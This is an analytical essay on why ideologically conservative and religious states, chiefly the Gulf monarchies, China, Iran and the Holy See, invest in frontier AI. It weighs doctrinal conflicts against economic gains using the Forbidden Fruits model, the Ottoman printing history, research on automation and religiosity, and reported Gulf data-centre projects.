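# Why ideologically conservative and religious states invest in frontier AI

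## Which states are meant, and where does AI conflict with their beliefs?

Several governments that base their authority on a religion or an official doctrine put money, electricity or diplomatic effort into artificial intelligence (AI). Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar buy shares in American AI companies and build data centres. China trains its own models, and Iran is trying to do the same under sanctions. The Holy See, the governing body of the Catholic Church, does not build AI but wants to influence the rules for it. AI can produce answers, images and arguments that each government's official beliefs forbid or contradict.

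Saudi Arabia shows the tension most plainly. Under its *Basic Law of Governance* (1992), the constitution is the Quran and the Sunnah (the traditions of Muhammad), only descendants of the founding king may rule, and the king is the final authority over courts, ministries and law-making. In November 2025 the kingdom agreed to a nationwide deployment of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025). Two months later an international row broke out over Grok because people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. On 18 February 2026 the Saudi state-backed firm HUMAIN said it had invested $3 billion in xAI, according to AFP's *Saudi's Humain invests $3 bn in Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

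### Ideological states and frontier AI

An ideological state is one whose rulers justify their authority by a religion or an official doctrine that law or institutions protect. Saudi Arabia meets both conditions. Its Basic Law derives the authority to govern from scripture and obliges the state to protect the faith. England has an established church but falls outside the definition, because British governments do not claim to hold office on the church's authority and citizens are free to deny its teaching. The UAE and Qatar fit more loosely. Islam is the official religion in both and Islamic law is a main source of legislation, but the ruling families base their authority at least as much on dynasty and prosperity. China fits without a religion, since the Communist Party rules in the name of Marxism-Leninism and its Chinese successors. For this group, "conservative" means conserving an official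 belief and does not refer to views on taxes or markets.

Every state has an ideology, and democracies also teach values in school and ban some speech. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. When the public rejects its views, a democratic government loses an election, whereas a government that rules in the name of a doctrine loses its justification for ruling.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the chips, data centres and capital needed to make and run them. The definition includes these inputs because without them the Gulf would almost drop out of the subject. In *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer for the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2026) argues that processing power, or compute, is scarce in a way that ordinary electricity is not, because only a handful of firms and countries have the supply chains, capital and expertise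 to produce the best of it. A state with cash and spare electricity can therefore matter a good deal without having a good model of its own.

### Five things "investing" can mean

Buying shares in AI laboratories is the simplest way to invest, but it does not let a minority shareholder decide what a chatbot tells people about God. MGX, an investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched with the state investor Mubadala and the technology group G42, has backed the competitors Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports a paper profit of about $20 billion on the Anthropic stake alone. Soliman adds that such stakes give Gulf states insight into new technology and opportunities to collaborate.

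Hosting compute means supplying the land, power and buildings for chips, whoever uses them. HUMAIN describes a 500-megawatt infrastructure partnership with xAI in Saudi Arabia. According to Soliman, the UAE aims to export computing capacity, so an Emirati data centre may mostly serve users on other continents.

Some states also train models, such as the UAE's Falcon family and HUMAIN's Arabic language model, ALLaM. Training gives a government the most control over content, since the developer picks the data and sets the rules for answers.

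Deploying AI exposes officials and citizens to it. In its Saudi announcement, xAI promised a "unified national AI layer" for public and private bodies. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers four agreements that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed in Abu Dhabi in November 2026. The planned uses range from government permits to Mubadala's investments.

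The last form is influencing the rules for AI, which takes no chips and little money. The clearest example is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from the Holy See's departments for doctrine and for culture and education. It offers guidelines for AI in work, medicine, schools and other areas, and is also meant for people outside the Church.

These activities don't all conflict with doctrine to the same degree. Owning shares in Anthropic doesn't expose people in Abu Dhabi to forbidden content, and a data centre that serves foreigners exposes them to little or none. The conflict begins when a government lets its own population use a model that somebody else trained. A state can therefore invest heavily in frontier AI and hardly face the conflict, which partly explains the Gulf's behaviour but doesn't explain the Grok agreement.

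### Where the conflicts lie

#### Who may speak for the doctrine

Governments that rule in the name of Islam care who issues fatwas, or religious legal opinions. In August 2010, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia decreed that only clerics associated with the Senior Council of Ulema, the state's body of scholars, could issue them. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American think tank, interpreted the decree as the state asserting its primacy over the religious establishment, but noted that similar restrictions had existed since at least 2005 with little enforcement. A chatbot will answer the same religious questions for anyone at any time, without state authorisation.

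In November 2026 Diyanet, Turkey's state directorate of religious affairs, hosted an international meeting of fatwa councils in Istanbul. The closing declaration included a warning against treating AI applications as a fatwa authority, according to Haberler's *Diyanet'in fetva toplantısı sonuç bildirgesinde yapay zeka uyarısı yer aldı* (2026). Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's official fatwa body, addresses the use of AI apps for seeking fatwas in its ruling *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, which also covers the conditions a person must meet to be a mufti (a scholar qualified to issue fatwas).

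The same Egyptian body has banned AI for interpreting the Quran, but it also runs a mobile app that takes religious questions from Muslims abroad and issued 3,470 fatwas in 2024 (Middle East AI News, *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation*). Saudi religious authorities went further and put an AI-powered robot, Manara, in Mecca's Grand Mosque. It answers worshippers from a stored database and connects them by video to senior clerics when a question is too hard. The authorities seem to accept AI in religious settings as long as an approved scholar is behind it.

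#### Forbidden content

Grok is an odd choice for a national deployment in Saudi Arabia, where the law requires "all means of expression" to use decent language and bans whatever injures human honour. In January 2026, Musk's platform X announced restrictions to stop the chatbot undressing images of real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

But the loudest complaints on record came from elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, calling the images "absolutely appalling, and unacceptable in decent society", and Britain's communications regulator contacted both X and xAI. A secular democracy and an Islamic monarchy can object to the same picture, but some ideological states also police blasphemy, apostasy and insults to a ruler, which Britain does not. A government that wants to keep such content off the screen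 can ask for filtering, which is already a familiar product.

#### Human uniqueness and the soul

This is a conflict of belief in the strict sense, and the Catholic Church has set out its side most carefully. *Antiqua et Nova* begins by distinguishing two meanings of "intelligence". AI researchers call a system intelligent when it produces the right outputs. In the Turing test, for example, a machine passes if a person cannot distinguish its behaviour from a human's. In Catholic teaching, human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, a unity of body and soul, and it includes willing, loving and grasping truth as well as solving problems. On this view, matching human outputs is no evidence that a machine thinks, and the note concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think.

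The Church's conclusion depends on its definition, and a functionalist, a philosopher who holds that a mind just is what it does, would reject both. For a believer, the definition has a great advantage because no benchmark score or mathematical proof by a machine can refute it. The note's factual claims are easier to challenge. It states that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and "currently" leaves room for that to change. This conflict barely exists for China, because Marxist materialism does not include belief in an immortal soul.

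#### Work, family and companionship

The Vatican note accepts that AI can raise productivity and create jobs. It also warns that AI can deskill workers, subject them to automated surveillance and make human labour lose its economic value, and it says AI should assist human judgement, not replace it. The note is harsher on companionship, warning that people who substitute interactions with technology for relationships with God and with others risk ending up with "a lifeless image". The two Bible passages it cites there are both about idolatry.

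Under Saudi Arabia's Basic Law, the family is the nucleus of society and its members should be raised in the Islamic creed and in obedience to those in authority. xAI's chatbot companions conflict with that ideal. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* describes "Ani", an animated girlfriend for paying Grok subscribers that becomes sexually explicit as the user builds a relationship with it. When xAI announced its Saudi agreement, it discussed government, enterprises and data centres but not the companions.

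#### New means of dissent

An assistant that can summarise a permit file can also draft a petition, translate a foreign report about a minister's business dealings, or put a banned sermon into plain modern Arabic. The Saudi Basic Law prohibits expression that leads to "sedition and division", a phrase broad enough to cover all three. Any authoritarian government worries about such uses, including secular ones such as China's under the Communist Party. The same model can also help the state, for example by reading a million private messages for the police.

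### Is the conflict as wide as it looks?

Probably not. The picture of faith or dogma recoiling from science fits these states badly.

Marxism-Leninism presents itself as a science of history and treats technology as the engine of progress, so a Chinese official who funds a laboratory is acting on the doctrine. On the Catholic side, *Antiqua et Nova* opens by quoting scripture and encouraging science and technology as part of human cooperation with God in creation. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law obliges the state to foster the sciences and encourage research. Its article on education lists instilling the creed and imparting skills in the same sentence and mentions no conflict between them.

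Gulf monarchies have official clerics, but the clerics do not govern. The Saudi king appoints and dismisses judges by royal order, and the state regulates the body that issues fatwas. For more than thirty years, clerics issued state-sponsored fatwas warning women against driving. The monarchy then decided to let women drive and overcame the clerical opposition. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) calls the shift in official religious opinion "blatant manipulation of religious institutions". If a Saudi king can override a position his scholars had held publicly for decades, a clerical objection to data centres is unlikely to delay him for long.

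This argument is limited because a ruler who claims to govern by scripture needs scholars whom people believe, and scholars presumably lose some credibility each time they reverse a position on command. A chatbot that lets citizens bypass the official scholars also weakens their credibility. The argument applies less well to Iran and the Holy See, where clerics themselves rule.

The conflict is therefore narrower than the premise suggests. These states have little objection to AI as science or industry, but they do object to some of what it can tell the public, especially on matters where the state claims the final say. A ruler in that position can block the technology, adapt the doctrine, or allow the technology and filter its output.

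### The cases side by side

| State | Source of authority | Main point of conflict | Form of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Hereditary king, under the Quran and Sunnah | Religious rulings from outside the official clergy; forbidden content | Shares, hosting and deployment; some Arabic models |
| UAE | Hereditary rulers of seven emirates; Islam is the official religion | Forbidden content; political speech | Shares, hosting and deployment; the Falcon models |
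| Qatar | Hereditary emir; Islam is the official religion | Forbidden content; political speech | Shares through its sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund); infrastructure through a new company, Qai |
| Iran | Senior Shia cleric, above the elected institutions | Rival religious authority; dissent | Domestic research and models, without legal access to the best chips |
| China | Communist Party, under Marxism-Leninism and its successors | Party doctrine and history; dissent | All five forms, including training near the frontier |
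| Holy See | The pope, as head of the Catholic Church | Human uniqueness and the soul; work and relationships | Shaping rules, through teaching and diplomacy |

Of these states, only China trains models near the frontier. The Gulf monarchies mainly fund and host AI, and their own models are well behind. Iran is cut off from advanced chips, foreign capital and the leading laboratories. The Holy See does not build AI at all.

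These differences seem to follow resources more closely than religion. Soliman cites a Boston Consulting Group ranking of AI readiness, based on more than thirty indicators, that puts Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the second-highest of four classes and Qatar one class lower, though all three are Sunni monarchies with oil or gas money. Iran's distance from the frontier is poor evidence that its clerics dislike AI, because sanctions would keep it there whatever they thought. Vatican City covers only about half a square kilometre, so its lack of a gigawatt data centre is also poor evidence of religious objections.

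## How do governments treat knowledge that enriches them but weakens doctrine?

Rulers had to weigh income against belief long before AI. *Forbidden Fruits* (Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2022) presents an economic model of this choice, in which scientific discoveries make a country more productive but some of its people less devout. The paper appeared online in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and its examples include Galileo, Darwin and the printing press.

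### The Forbidden Fruits model

The model follows one generation at a time, through youth and old age. Two numbers describe the country, its level of knowledge and productivity (*a*) and the strength of its religious belief (*b*). Religious citizens are the majority and, in the simple version, control the state.

A discovery arrives with probability λ. If it spreads, productivity rises by a fraction γ, from *a* to (1 + γ)*a*. Most discoveries, such as a better steel alloy, have no effect on faith. But a share *p* of them, such as the theory of evolution, contradict doctrine. When one of those spreads, belief falls by a fraction δ, from *b* to (1 − δ)*b*.

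The state decides whether to pay for censors before it knows whether a discovery will come. Their cost, φ(*a*), rises with the country's knowledge, because ideas are harder to contain in a more sophisticated society. If the state pays, the censors block every discovery that erodes belief and let the others through.

If the state lets a belief-eroding discovery spread, the clergy can reinterpret the doctrine to fit it. Bénabou and colleagues call this doctrinal adaptation "repair". It costs the clergy η*b*, where η is higher if the state enforces a single religion. In the simple version of their model, repair restores belief completely. In their clearest example, a Church synod in Paris in 1210 forbade people to read Aristotle's books on nature, on pain of excommunication. Thomas Aquinas later distinguished what reason can establish from what faith reveals, and the Church absorbed Aristotle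 into its own teaching.

In old age the government taxes and spends. A unit of secular public goods, such as roads, is worth ν to everybody. A unit of religious goods, such as temples or clergy salaries, is worth *b* to believers. The government therefore buys religious goods only if *b* is at least ν, and G(*b*) is the amount it buys. The clergy adapt when

G(*b*) − (1 − δ) · G((1 − δ)*b*) ≥ η

The left side of the condition is what believers get from religious goods if belief holds, minus what they get if it erodes, per unit of belief. The condition holds only in a middle band of religiosity. Where belief is weak, the state funds no religious goods anyway, so the clergy have nothing to save. If belief is very strong, the state will keep paying after some erosion, so the clergy don't need to act. The clergy have the most to lose in between, where one discovery could push *b* below ν and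 end the funding.

If the clergy will not adapt, a very devout state blocks when

R⁻¹(φ(*a*)) ≤ λ*p* · [V(*b*) − (1 + γ) · V((1 − δ)*b*)]

The left side is the tax rate that pays for the censors. V is the well-being of believers in old age, per unit of productivity, at a given strength of belief. The bracket thus compares a poorer country whose faith is intact with a richer one whose faith is weaker, and λ*p* is the probability that the choice comes up at all. (In a country only just devout enough to fund religion, V(ν) replaces V((1 − δ)*b*), because after the erosion even believers would rather have roads.)

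Suppose a discovery raises productivity by 10% but erodes religious belief. Blocking it can be worthwhile only if that erosion would cut believers' well-being by more than about 9%, and even then the benefit has to cover the cost of the censors. Censors cost more in a more advanced country, so it needs a more devout population before blocking is worthwhile. The state never blocks a discovery when it expects the clergy to adapt doctrine, since it then gets the productivity and keeps the belief.

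### Who decides, and where countries end up

The full version also divides people by income, which gives four classes: religious rich, religious poor, secular rich and secular poor. No class is a majority, so each must decide whether to seek power or stand aside for an ally.

Bénabou and colleagues prove that the religious rich always get the science policy they want. When they oppose blocking science, the secular rich and the secular poor agree with them, and the three groups form a majority. When they favour blocking it, the religious poor agree, and believers are also a majority. The religious rich have a worldly motive for blocking science, because if the religious poor lose some of their faith, they may join the secular poor and vote (or fight) for higher taxes on the rich.

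The effect of inequality therefore depends on how devout the country is. In a moderately religious country, greater inequality makes the rich more afraid of that alliance, so they block more knowledge. In a very devout country, they feel safe because the poor will stay loyal even if their faith weakens somewhat, so they let in more knowledge to profit from it.

Bénabou and colleagues make an exception for rentier elites, who live off natural resources. New knowledge adds little to their income, so these elites put doctrine first. They cite a 2015 report that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE invested proportionately less in research than Malaysia and Jordan. This reasoning suggests that the Gulf would be unlikely to fund AI, yet Abu Dhabi's MGX has backed three competing frontier laboratories. One possible explanation is that shares in a laboratory turn oil money into wealth that does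 grow with new knowledge.

In the long run, countries settle into one of three regimes. In the "Western-European" regime, the state blocks no ideas, the clergy do not adapt, belief declines, and public money goes to secular purposes. In the "Theocratic" regime, the state blocks threatening ideas and spends heavily on religion, so the clergy have no reason to adapt, and only discoveries that don't threaten doctrine raise productivity. In the "American" regime, the state allows new science, religious groups keep adapting, and belief remains stable.

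A moderately theocratic country can leave theocracy without a crisis. Discoveries that don't threaten doctrine slowly raise *a* until censorship is no longer worthwhile. The state then stops blocking the discoveries that do threaten doctrine, and belief declines into the range where the clergy adapt.

Bénabou and colleagues also calculate how likely countries are to change regime over 25 years. A country that starts in the "American" regime has a 63% chance of being in it 25 years later, a 17% chance of being in a more secular regime and a 20% chance of being in a more theocratic one. Only 5 of those 20 percentage points are for strong theocracy, the kind that blocks knowledge that weakens doctrine. A country that starts at either extreme has about an 80% chance of staying there.

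These figures follow from numbers that the three economists chose as plausible and call "back of the envelope", not from historical estimates: a 24% chance each year of a discovery that adds 10% to productivity, a quarter of discoveries eroding belief, a 2% chance of a religious revival and a 1% chance of a crisis of faith. The economists come close to assuming that theocracy persists. Once the state blocks every threatening idea, only a crisis of faith can weaken belief, and at 1% a year 78% of theocracies would get through 25 years without one. On the same numbers, the productivity loss from blocking is large but builds slowly. After 25 years, a country that never blocks is 16% more productive than one that does, and after a century it is 82% more productive.

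### An invented example

In a made-up example, AI brings a ruler a gain of 10 and a loss of belief worth 12. The ruler bears that loss, as well as a loss of 1 from blocking AI or 3 from adapting the doctrine. Adapting the doctrine cuts the loss of belief from 12 to 3.

| Response | Gain of 10 | Gain of 3, as under sanctions | Gain of 3, plus security worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit AI, leave doctrine alone | 10 − 12 = −2 | 3 − 12 = −9 | 9 − 12 = −3 |
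| Block AI | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Admit AI, adapt doctrine | 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 | 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 | 9 − 3 − 3 = 3 |

With the full gain from AI, the ruler adapts. Sanctions that keep out good chips reduce the gain to 3, and blocking becomes the least bad choice. If AI also helps defend the country or the regime, the ruler goes back to adapting. On these numbers, adapting beats blocking whenever AI is worth more than 5 to the ruler, whether that value comes from economic gains or security.

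The result depends on who bears the cost of adaptation. In *Forbidden Fruits*, the clergy do. If they did here, the ruler under sanctions would get 3 − 3 = 0 from adapted AI, which is better than −1, and would admit it even without the security benefit. Bénabou and colleagues report that their main results survive if Church and state act as one. The invented version probably suits Saudi Arabia better, since a reversal by the official scholars also has a cost for the king.

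The security benefit is also an addition. In *Forbidden Fruits* no rival state takes advantage of a country that has fallen 16% behind.

### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

Gutenberg printed his Bible in the 1450s, and presses soon spread across Europe. Ottoman Muslims had no official press until 1727, when İbrahim Müteferrika set one up in Istanbul. Bénabou and colleagues call printing "the most striking case of blocking" and cite a 1515 decree by Sultan Selim I that made it punishable by death.

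Nobody has found a decree in which an Ottoman sultan banned printing. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story of a ban to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. Ottoman writers took it up in the nineteenth century, and historians repeated it in the twentieth. Its earliest known source is André Thevet, a French priest who wrote in 1584 that two sultans had forbidden printed books on pain of death. Thevet gave no evidence, according to Blair (2023), in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*. Schwartz did find two decrees about printing, but neither bans it. One, from 1588, protects merchants who import books in Arabic script, and the other is Müteferrika's permit.

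The dates are also odd. Thevet says Sultan Bayezid II issued the original ban in 1483. Leber, in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, points out that a Florentine merchant gave Bayezid a printed geography book that year, and that Jews from Spain opened a press in Istanbul ten years later.

Still, the missing decree is weak evidence that printing was never banned. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) note in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so this one would be missing even if a sultan had issued it. They believe that some severe restriction existed. The 1727 permit says that printing will be "unveiled like a bride", which is a strange way to describe a technology that was already legal. They add that the printed books in Arabic script from before the eighteenth century all came from abroad. But there was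 at least a little printing within the empire. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) presents tax receipts that were block-printed in the 1690s, perhaps for the government or perhaps by forgers.

If there was a restriction, religious belief may not have been the reason for it. Ogier de Busbecq, a Habsburg ambassador in Istanbul in the 1550s, remarked that the Turks readily copied cannons but refused printing and public clocks. He attributed the refusal to religious beliefs that printed scripture would no longer be scripture and that public clocks would undermine the muezzins, who call people to prayer.

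Coşgel and colleagues explain the same contrast by tax revenue. Clerics persuaded people that the sultan had a right to their taxes, and the clerics' influence depended on students learning texts aloud from a teacher. Cheap books would have made taxes harder to collect by weakening the clerics, whereas guns made taxes easier to collect by strengthening the army. On this account, a sultan could restrict printing even if he didn't care whether it was impious.

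Leber's explanation is that few Ottoman Muslims wanted printed books and imports were enough for those who did. Pektaş (2015), in *The beginnings of printing in the Ottoman capital*, adds that Muslim readers prized fine handwriting and that European printers struggled to produce books those readers liked. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, lists opposition from scribes and the difficulty of Arabic type among the reasons historians have proposed. The type cannot have been the main obstacle, because Italian printers were printing with it in the sixteenth century.

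Events after 1727 seem to favour Leber. The permit listed as many as ten benefits of printing, but according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire began in earnest only in the next century. If a ban had been keeping books from many eager readers, printing should have grown rapidly after Müteferrika's press opened.

However, the permit excluded religious books. According to Leber's own evidence, Jews, Armenians and Greeks in Constantinople mostly wanted religious books, and Muslims may well have wanted the same. If so, the sultan had legalised printing for everything except the likely bestsellers, and the restriction was partly responsible for low demand. *Forbidden Fruits* relies too heavily on this case. There is plenty of evidence that sultans allowed some kinds of printing and not others, but no good evidence of a total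 ban.

### Filtering and separation of uses

The state in *Forbidden Fruits* either stops a belief-eroding discovery completely or admits it completely. Real governments have two more options.

Filtering means admitting a technology while controlling its content. In an early example, the 1727 permit allowed Müteferrika to print dictionaries and histories but not the Quran. The Catholic Church similarly targeted Protestant tracts rather than the press itself. A chatbot's developer can filter by choosing the training data, giving the model standing instructions, or checking its answers before the user sees them.

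Separation of uses means letting researchers, industry and the state use a technology freely while restricting what the public sees. A government might let its oil company run an unrestricted model on seismic data and give citizens a much more restricted assistant. The Ottoman Empire is only a partial precedent, because it separated communities rather than uses. Jews and Armenians printed in their own alphabets while Muslims had no press for Arabic script. A rule about typefaces is easier to enforce than a list of banned titles, as Coşgel and colleagues note, since an inspector can recognise an alphabet without reading the book.

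Together with blocking and doctrinal adaptation, that makes four responses, and a government can use several at once.

Coşgel and colleagues also show when a ruler gains the most tax revenue by partly restricting a technology. Let θ measure how freely people may use the technology, from 1 (not at all) to some maximum. Output rises in proportion to θ. The share of output the ruler can collect in tax is multiplied by e^(*k*θ), where *k* is negative if the technology weakens the ruler's legitimacy. Revenue is therefore proportional to θ · e^(*k*θ). When *k* is negative, this peaks at θ = −1/*k*, so partial restriction raises the most revenue if −1/*k* lies between 1 and the maximum.

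In an invented case where full use would triple output and *k* is −0.5, revenue peaks at θ = 2, between a ban and full freedom. The ruler collects about 10% more there than under full freedom and about 21% more than under a ban. The ruler would ban the technology if *k* were below −1 and leave it alone if *k* were above −1/3.

This calculation looks too pessimistic for AI because it assumes that the most productive uses are also the most dangerous, so that each extra restriction reduces output. Using AI to write software is worth a great deal and raises no theological objections, while a chatbot's opinions on the Prophet's companions add little to national income. If filtering those opinions does not make the model worse at its other work, a ruler can restrict them and keep nearly all the money from software.

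### Does AI weaken belief at all?

*Forbidden Fruits* is about fundamental science, which Bénabou and colleagues contrast with the specific devices studied in earlier economic work. The distinction isn't strict, since they extend the argument to contraception and the printing press is also a device. But it matters for AI because a government that dislikes a chatbot's answer can ask the developer to change it within days, while the Church could not change the astronomical facts that contradicted its doctrine. It convicted Galileo in 1633 and did not allow Catholics to teach that the Earth goes round the Sun until 1822.

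The model extends to official ideologies such as Communism, and Bénabou and colleagues mention China as a current case. They leave out political ideas because rulers with no ideology suppress those too. The theory therefore doesn't cover a citizen who uses a chatbot to draft a petition, even if the petition worries the police.

The bigger assumption, that new knowledge erodes belief, is doubtful for science in general. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which contact with science often had little effect on people's religiosity. The paper argues that automation (robots and AI) is different because people have long used religion for practical ends, such as curing an illness or predicting the weather, and machines that do these things give people less reason to turn to religion.

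Their largest study covers 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. The share of people who called religion important in their daily lives fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many industrial robots and hardly changed in countries with few. The link held after controls for income, population, mobile phones, electricity and attitudes to matters such as divorce. A comparison of 110 American metropolitan areas gave a similar figure.

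Jackson and colleagues got the same result when they excluded majority-Muslim countries, which had few robots and little religious decline. The finding therefore does not depend on those countries, but it does not show how more automation would affect them. Industrial robots are also a poor proxy for chatbots that answer questions about God.

The New Zealand study, which draws on a survey of 69,021 people between 2009 and 2020, found a larger difference. It measures exposure to AI by how important programming is in a person's job, so a web developer in 2010 counts as heavily exposed. For people whose jobs were one standard deviation above average in exposure, the odds of believing in God were 45% lower. When the researchers compared people with themselves over time, using the 5,542 who had answered at least six rounds, more exposure went with odds only about 2% lower. Most of the larger gap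 may therefore reflect who becomes a programmer.

The most relevant evidence for Muslim countries comes from a study of an Indonesian food manufacturer that was introducing AI. Of the 238 employees studied, 191 were Muslim. Employees who used AI more in one week reported less religious commitment the next, even after adjustment for how religious they had been at the start (a standardised effect of −0.19, p = 0.03). The study covered only one company over three weeks, and AI use was not randomly assigned. A hard week with a new system could also leave people less time for prayer without weakening their faith.

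Jackson and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate cause from effect. Of 1,371 participants, about half read about AI advances such as ChatGPT and the rest read about science such as photosynthesis. The AI group scored 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale of religious conviction. However, the scale measured whether the reading had strengthened participants' conviction and made them feel closer to God, so a believer could score low without having lost any faith. The groups may have differed only because reading about photosynthesis reminds people of a creator more than reading about a chatbot does.

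Later in 2023, some of the same researchers concluded that exposure to robot preachers weakens religious commitment (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023, *Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment*). If that applies in Mecca, the Manara robot in the Grand Mosque could weaken the commitment of the worshippers it serves, even though senior clerics stand behind its answers.

Rulers care about loyalty to the state and trust in its religious scholars, which these studies don't quite measure. A Saudi citizen could pray as often as before but stop trusting the king's scholars, or lose interest in prayer but remain loyal to the king. The studies also don't measure belief in Marxism-Leninism. They suggest that automation may weaken religion somewhat, but the best evidence comes from places unlike the Gulf or Iran.

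In *Forbidden Fruits*, belief erodes because a discovery contradicts doctrine, and censors can filter out contradictions. Jackson and colleagues think belief erodes because the machine is useful. If the effect is real and they are right about its cause, even a filter that caught every blasphemous sentence would not prevent it. Separating uses would not help much either, since the Indonesian employees encountered AI at work.

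A ruler might not need to respond if AI weakens belief only slightly. In the invented example with a gain of 10, the ruler does best to admit AI and leave doctrine alone if doing so would reduce belief by less than 6.

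## Why do the Gulf monarchies put oil money into AI?

Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar get much of their revenue from oil and gas, and they spend part of it on AI. In return, their rulers could want an income that outlasts oil, American protection, standing abroad, and jobs and services that keep citizens loyal. They could weigh any of these gains against a loss of religious belief. A government's purchases help show which gains it wants, since one that wanted only income could simply buy shares in AI laboratories.

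### Who owns what

Most of the Emirati money comes from Abu Dhabi, the emirate with nearly all of the country's oil. Its main AI company, G42, is backed by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). MGX, which has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, has raised $49 billion through an AI fund and aims for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

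Saudi Arabia's AI funding starts with the Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign wealth fund of about $900 billion, which launched the AI company HUMAIN in May 2025. On 1 November 2026, the PIF and Aramco, the state oil company, announced in a joint statement that Aramco had acquired 49% of HUMAIN and the PIF was keeping 51% (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus computing and other digital assets (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026).

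The Saudi state owns most of Aramco, so the deal brought HUMAIN hardly any outside money. It moved part of the cost from the fund to Aramco. The cash is also less than the $3 billion HUMAIN put into xAI in February.

Qatar started later. Its sovereign wealth fund launched the AI company Qai in December 2025, and Qai soon announced a joint venture with Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, that plans to invest $20 billion in AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad.

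### Announced, contracted and operating capacity

Developers measure a data centre's size by how much electricity it can use. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), or roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The biggest Gulf project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The two countries' presidents unveiled it in May 2025 as a 5 GW site, with work starting on the first 1 GW, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). That first gigawatt is a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that by early December 2026, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 MW and was starting to commission them. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100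 MW centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate.

HUMAIN's sites are at an earlier stage. HUMAIN and DataVolt, a data-centre developer, have begun work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Eastmoney's *HUMAIN与DataVolt扩大合作 启动沙特AI数据中心建设* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected opening date. In October 2026 HUMAIN was still inviting bids to build another 100 MW in Riyadh, a contract that MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) values at about $1 billion.

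| Project | Announced | Under contract or construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | First phase of 1 GW | None yet; 200 MW in commissioning |
| Khazna centre, Ajman | 100 MW | 100 MW, close to handover | None yet |
| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW, due in 2028 | None |
| HUMAIN centre, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option to reach 200 MW | Out to tender in October 2026 | None |
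| All Saudi data centres | 3 GW by 2030 from HUMAIN alone | Includes the two Saudi sites above | 467 MW in early 2026 |

Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data centre capacity, according to official data cited in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026), about seven times the 68 MW of 2021. That total includes data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

Khazna is commissioning 200 MW, which is 4% of the capacity announced for the Abu Dhabi campus. HUMAIN's target for 2030 was 1.9 GW when Hancock wrote in September 2026, and 3 GW by November. A gigawatt of capacity can't be built in two months, so the figures in the announced column reflect ambition more than computing capacity.

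In its latest chip order, in October 2026, HUMAIN expanded its partnership with Nvidia, the American chipmaker, by up to 84 MW of AI capacity. HUMAIN says this amounts to about 27,000 chips, and it expects the first to go into service in late 2026 and more in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The announcement did not include a contract value.

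### Energy, capital and centralised rule

Most governments could not supply 5 GW to a single project. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. A Gulf state can burn its own gas to supply that power, but it then gives up the income from selling that gas abroad.

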